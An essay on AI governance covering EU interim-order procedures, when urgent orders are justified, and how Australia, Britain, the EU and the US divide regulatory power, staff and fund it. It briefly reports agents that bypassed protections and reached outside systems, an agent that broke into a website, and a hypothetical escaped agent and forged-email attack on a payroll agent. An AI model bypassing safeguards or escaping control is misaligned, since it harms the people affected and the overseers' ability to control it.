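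The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how the Commission may proceed against the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, even before formal proceedings begin. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one but the company has not yet had a full chance to rebut it. The matter must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

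The regulation sets no time limit for an interim order and no conditions for lifting it. A company might argue in court that the Commission exceeded its powers, because Article 101 authorises it to write detailed procedures for fines and does not mention interim orders. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction.

EU product law gives companies some procedural rights, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that extends them to model providers. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

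Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Under Article 7, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline.

Article 8 lets the company see the evidence once it has the preliminary findings. The company receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets removed, but only its outside lawyers and experts can see unredacted documents. This protects rivals' secrets but can weaken the company's defence, because the engineer best able to explain a disputed log may not be allowed to read it. The outside team has one week to request a version that the engineer can see.

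If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, Article 6 requires it to close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks a binding commitment, if the decision relied on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. If the case began with a complaint from a firm that builds on the model, that firm can comment before the case closes. The article gives no such right to people harmed by the model.

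Under Article 10, the Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restart the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For an infringement that ended in July 2026, a request in July 2030 would move the deadline from July 2031 to July 2035, and further requests could extend it only to July 2036. Article 11 gives the Commission another five years to collect a fine once it is final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with a similar ten-year limit that would affect Google's and Meta's AI.

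### Speed against fairness

Twenty-one days is a short time for the payroll firm to answer a charge that could cost it €600 million, but the version of the AI system described in the findings may no longer exist by the time it replies. The board can still take its time over a fine, because a fine punishes past conduct, but an order to prevent harm has to take effect before the next payday.

An order should also describe the forbidden behaviour instead of naming a version, because an order against version 4.2 would stop covering the agent as soon as the firm released version 4.3. An order worded as "No version of the agent may change bank details without confirming the change by phone" would still apply after the update.

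How much evidence an urgent order needs depends on what it would cost if the board were wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm it would do before the hearing, and *C* the cost of the order, which people bear whether or not the fault is real. If the order would prevent all of the harm, it is worth making when

*qH* > *C*.

Suppose the 18 employees would each lose €2,500, so *H* is €45,000, and the board is only 30% sure of the fault. The expected harm is then €13,500. Confirming changes by phone for a month might cost employers €5,000, so that order is justified. Switching the agent off might cost employees €20 each in overdraft fees, or €1.8 million in total, and would not be justified even if the board were certain of the fault. A board can therefore issue a narrow order on weaker evidence than a broad one, but it should be cautious about calculations like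 this when the possible harm is very large and nobody can estimate its probability.

Companies have good reason to fear urgent orders. Customers who leave during a shutdown may not come back even if the board later admits its mistake, and a government could use a vague safety claim to punish a company it dislikes. A board's statute should therefore require every urgent order to include written reasons when issued and to expire after, say, ten working days unless someone who did not issue it agrees to renew it. A court should also be able to suspend the order within days.

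The order should state what would end it early. The board could send the payroll agent 3,000 varied forged emails and lift the order if the agent changed no bank details. If the tests were automated, the firm could learn the result before the next payday.

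## One regulator or several

Governments disagree about which public body should have the power to order a block on an AI system such as a payroll agent. A country can create a single AI regulator, rely on the regulators it already has, divide the work between two levels of government, or give audit, inquiry and enforcement to separate bodies.

Suppose a woman asks her personal AI agent to find a savings account with a better interest rate. The agent acts on a fraudulent advertisement on a social network and sends the advertiser £8,000 and a copy of her passport. Her case involves a payment, personal data, an advertisement and the way a company sold her the agent, so it could fall to several regulators or to none.

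| Arrangement | Expertise | Gaps | Duplication | Risk of capture | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI regulator | Strong on AI, weak on banking or medicine | Companies outside its legal definition of AI | Overlaps with every sector regulator | High, because companies need to win over only one body | Slow to set up, then fast |
| Existing regulators that coordinate | Strong on each sector, weaker on AI | Harm that belongs to no sector | Several may question the same company | Lower, because companies face several bodies | Fast to start, slower when a case needs several of them |
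| Two levels | Model specialists at the centre, product inspectors below | Products with few legal duties | Moderate | Local authorities may favour local employers | Slow when one level needs the other's evidence |
| Separate bodies | Each specialises in one job | Findings that nobody acts on | Companies hand over the same logs more than once | Lowest, because each body can expose the others' failures | Slower at each handover |

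### A single regulator in Australia

A single regulator gives the woman one place to complain and lets a country gather its scarce AI specialists in one team. It can also save time. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, and delays like that are becoming more dangerous. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

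On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, notify the government quickly of incidents, and publish their safety plans. The regulator could impose large fines.

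The government has decided to create this regulator, but it cannot exist until parliament passes an act. The government had already planned to introduce AI legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The bill will have to define "frontier company", provide a budget, and set out who can appoint and who can dismiss the regulator's head.

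The rapid review recommends some measures only for consideration. By accepting those recommendations, the government has agreed to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations but has not committed to any. Compulsory incident reporting is further along because Albanese promised it separately.

Defining who falls under the regulator may be the hardest part of the bill. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, asks whether a regulator would cover every company that develops AI for its own use, which would include the retailer Walmart. A threshold based on computing power is easier to apply, but the institute objects that risk depends heavily on where people use a system. Limiting the Australian regulator to frontier companies keeps its job manageable, but could leave out the firm that sold the woman her agent if that firm had built it on somebody else's model.

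Australia's regulator would also work alongside other bodies. The deputy prime minister said that the Australian AI Safety Institute would test new models. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the national standards. The Attorney-General's Department published a division of work in July under which the communications minister leads on a "digital duty of care", the attorney-general on privacy and the employment minister on AI in the workplace. The new regulator will need agreements with all of them, or the woman's complaint could still be passed between offices.

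### Existing regulators in the United Kingdom

In Britain, four regulators could take up parts of her case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers the payment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers the passport, Ofcom covers the social network, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers the promises the company made when it sold the agent. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

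The ICO moved first, disclosing in October 2026 that it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and uses of agents, some of which had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Its director of technology regulation said, "The fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also announced that, after two years of scrutiny, ten developers had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. It had paused its work with an eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot.

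The ICO then asked for evidence on subjects such as agents' security, their logs and who is legally responsible for the data they handle. The answers will inform a statutory code, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026).

In *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), published on 30 October, the four regulators explained how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor and the AI minister, to report on their joint work and set out what they expect of companies (DRCF, 2026). They complained in the letter that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026). A company can ignore such a complaint with little risk unless one of the four regulators has a specific power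 to use against it.

Even so, the arrangement produced a result within weeks. Meta told the CMA that it planned to launch its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. The CMA (2026) raised concerns about consumers' statutory rights, and Meta made its terms fairer before the launch on 24 November. This required no new law or regulator. But the CMA did not identify the changes, so it is hard to tell how much they matter. The four regulators have also set up a single form for reporting problems with agents, so the woman would not have to work out which regulator is responsible for her problem.

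There are two gaps. The first is agents that use public services on people's behalf. Loosemore points out that the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers, and that nobody senior in government has published a position on these agents. An agent that fills in a benefits claim wrongly could leave someone unable to pay their rent. The second gap is harm during testing. The ICO can ask about an escaped agent because personal data may be involved, but if the agent only shut down a warehouse's computers, none of the four regulators would clearly be in charge. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs in September that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond.

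### Two levels in the EU and the United States

If the woman lived in Lyon and her agent came from a small French firm that used an American model, French authorities would examine the agent and the EU's AI Office would examine the model. This division is sensible because 27 countries do not each need a team that can evaluate the most advanced models.

The AI Act has some rules for cases that involve both levels. If the same company makes the model and the product, the AI Office can supervise both. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office must pass on what is relevant within 30 days. Thirty days is quick enough for preparing a fine, but very slow if the agent is still sending people's savings to thieves. Many governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming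 their authorities.

EU data protection law shows what capture can look like in such a system. Ireland supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there, and for years critics accused its regulator of being too lenient with them. In 2023, a board of all the EU's data protection authorities instructed the Irish regulator to fine Meta over data transfers, and the regulator fined the company €1.2 billion. The upper level can therefore correct a lenient authority, but in that case it took years.

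The United States also regulates AI at two levels, but nobody designed them to fit together. State offices handle incident reports and lawsuits under laws like California's SB 53, while federal agencies cover particular uses of AI. The AI Now Institute's examples are the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which covers medical devices.

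Some members of Congress want a stronger federal role. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that released an advanced system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Others want to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, because only Congress or the courts can do that.

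A national rule would spare developers from following several sets of deadlines and definitions, which is a reasonable aim. But Congress could remove the states' rules without replacing them. California would then stop receiving incident reports, and a federal office might not receive them instead.

Federal agencies that apply old laws to AI agents also face more legal risk because, since 2024, American courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore recommends that Congress expressly give any new AI agency the power to interpret unclear terms in its statute.

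### Separate bodies for separate jobs

England's health service separates inquiry from audit and enforcement. The Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which opened in 2023, studies what went wrong without assigning blame.

In July 2025, a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the investigators into the Care Quality Commission, as part of an effort to simplify a crowded set of safety bodies. Hospitals had a fair complaint about overlapping recommendations, but the move would bring back the kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to take the NTSB out of the transport department.

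In the savings case, a separate inquiry body would rerun the agent to find out why it relied on the advertisement, and the FCA would decide whether a company had broken a financial rule. Both would need the agent's logs and engineers who can read them. A country with only a few dozen such engineers in public service may not be able to staff two good teams.

### Staff, pay and money

A board needs staff time to use any of its powers. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, who together work 7,920 days a year at 220 days each. If one evaluation takes six people 60 days each, or 360 days in total, the unit could complete 22 a year if it did nothing else. A thorough inquiry, with ten people working 80 days each, would take 800 days, slightly more than two evaluations. Spending ten days on each of 30 companies' answers to an information request would take 300 days, slightly less than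 one evaluation.

Older supervisors are far larger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more than 2,500 employees, Britain's FCA roughly 5,000 and the EU's aviation safety agency roughly 800. These comparisons are rough because the FCA oversees tens of thousands of firms and the AI Office has staff outside the evaluation unit. The number of inspectors per site may be a better measure. The nuclear commission keeps at least two inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant. Two inspectors at each of the 30 or so companies that received the AI Office's first requests would take about 60 people.

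Pay is part of the problem. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, Congress let American bank regulators set salaries above the normal government scale. An AI board could have the same freedom, but it would still pay much less than a leading AI company. Interesting work and access to models that few outsiders see could still attract some people, but the board could lose many of them after two or three years.

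Secondment, in which staff join the board temporarily while keeping their old job, can fill gaps quickly. Universities, banks' technology teams and other regulators are safer sources than AI companies, whose engineers would expect to return to the company under investigation. Similar conflicts arise at the top of public bodies. Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research funding agency ARIA, intended to stay in that post after taking a senior role at Anthropic. In her September letter to the AI minister, the committee chair Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA (House of Commons).

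A levy on companies can pay for a larger staff. A board with 300 employees, at a total cost of £200,000 each, would need £60 million a year. A 0.1% levy on combined company revenue of £60 billion would cover this. The nuclear commission and the FCA already get most or all of their money from the industries they regulate.

The way the government sets the levy can affect how companies treat the regulator. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that companies' fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. Companies that pay for fast reviews and check that they got them are treating the regulator somewhat like a supplier. A legislature can avoid this by fixing the levy in law and having the board account for the money only to the legislature.

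### The case against a new board

Critics can point out that existing law already works. The CMA got Meta to change its terms, the ICO got changes from ten developers, and California sued OpenAI without waiting for a new regulator. Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful, because victims can claim damages. Insurers, who unlike officials have their own money at stake, can strengthen that incentive by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them.

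This argument is strong for ordinary products. If a dental clinic's agent orders too many gloves, contract law is enough. The argument is weaker when the victim cannot prove what happened inside a model that someone else owns, or when the harm would cost more than the company is worth. Insurers also need records of past losses to set prices, and they have few for AI agents. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Nuclear power suggests insurance and inspection can work together, since American law requires plant operators to carry insurance and the government still inspects them.

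A second worry is that rules entrench large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers. A $1 million audit costs a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.005% of it, but costs a start-up with $10 million in revenue 10%. Some evidence for this comes from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors shortly after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The market for these vendors became 17% more concentrated, though the effect had faded by the end of that year.

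Exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California and New York do, protects competition but somewhat reduces safety. Public funding for small firms' audits would avoid that trade-off, though taxpayers or larger companies would have to pay for it.

The critics' last objection is that a board adds to the power of the state. Officials who can read a company's logs and switch off its product could use those powers against political opponents or for surveillance. A single regulator makes the danger greater, because whoever controls it holds all of those powers. However, governments already use such power without a board, as the US Commerce Department did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic. A board that must publish its reasons and answer to a court would restrain the state more, but only if the law also stopped ministers from bypassing it.

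These objections favour a board with a narrow remit. It would be most useful where existing regulators have no clear role, such as in the testing and internal use of advanced models.

### Incidents that cross borders

The Medicare agent ran on an American company's systems and broke into an Australian website. Small countries cannot evaluate every foreign model themselves, so they have good reason to accept each other's audits. The EU and the United States already accept each other's inspections of drug factories. Before relying on European inspections, the FDA assessed the inspectors of every EU country, finishing in 2019. AI boards would have to assess each other in the same way. They would also need common criteria, the right to repeat a sample of each other's tests, and notice when a model changed after its audit.

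Mutual recognition depends on trust, which one serious failure can damage. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, European officials stopped relying on the American regulator's assessment of the aircraft and did their own before letting it fly again. An agreement on AI audits should likewise let a regulator do its own audit when it no longer trusts another's.

Joint inquiries are harder, because investigators need to share secret evidence. The AI Now Institute notes that even within one country, agencies need legal authority to exchange confidential information. Export rules could also hinder inquiries between countries. The June order against Anthropic would have stopped Australian investigators from rerunning any model it covered, because of its ban on foreign nationals. An agreement between the Australian and US governments could let named investigators use such a model in a secure laboratory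 in the United States.

Two proposals from November 2026 aim to widen cooperation. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

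The compact could create shared expectations about what companies and governments disclose, which would make it easier for a country like Australia to complain when a warning arrives 83 days late. As announced, it would not create an inspectorate or give anyone the power to demand a log. The UN proposal goes further and calls for independent oversight, but governments have not agreed on who would carry it out or with what powers. Two or three countries that want joint inquiries sooner could start by agreeing on who leads, who preserves the evidence and who may run the model.
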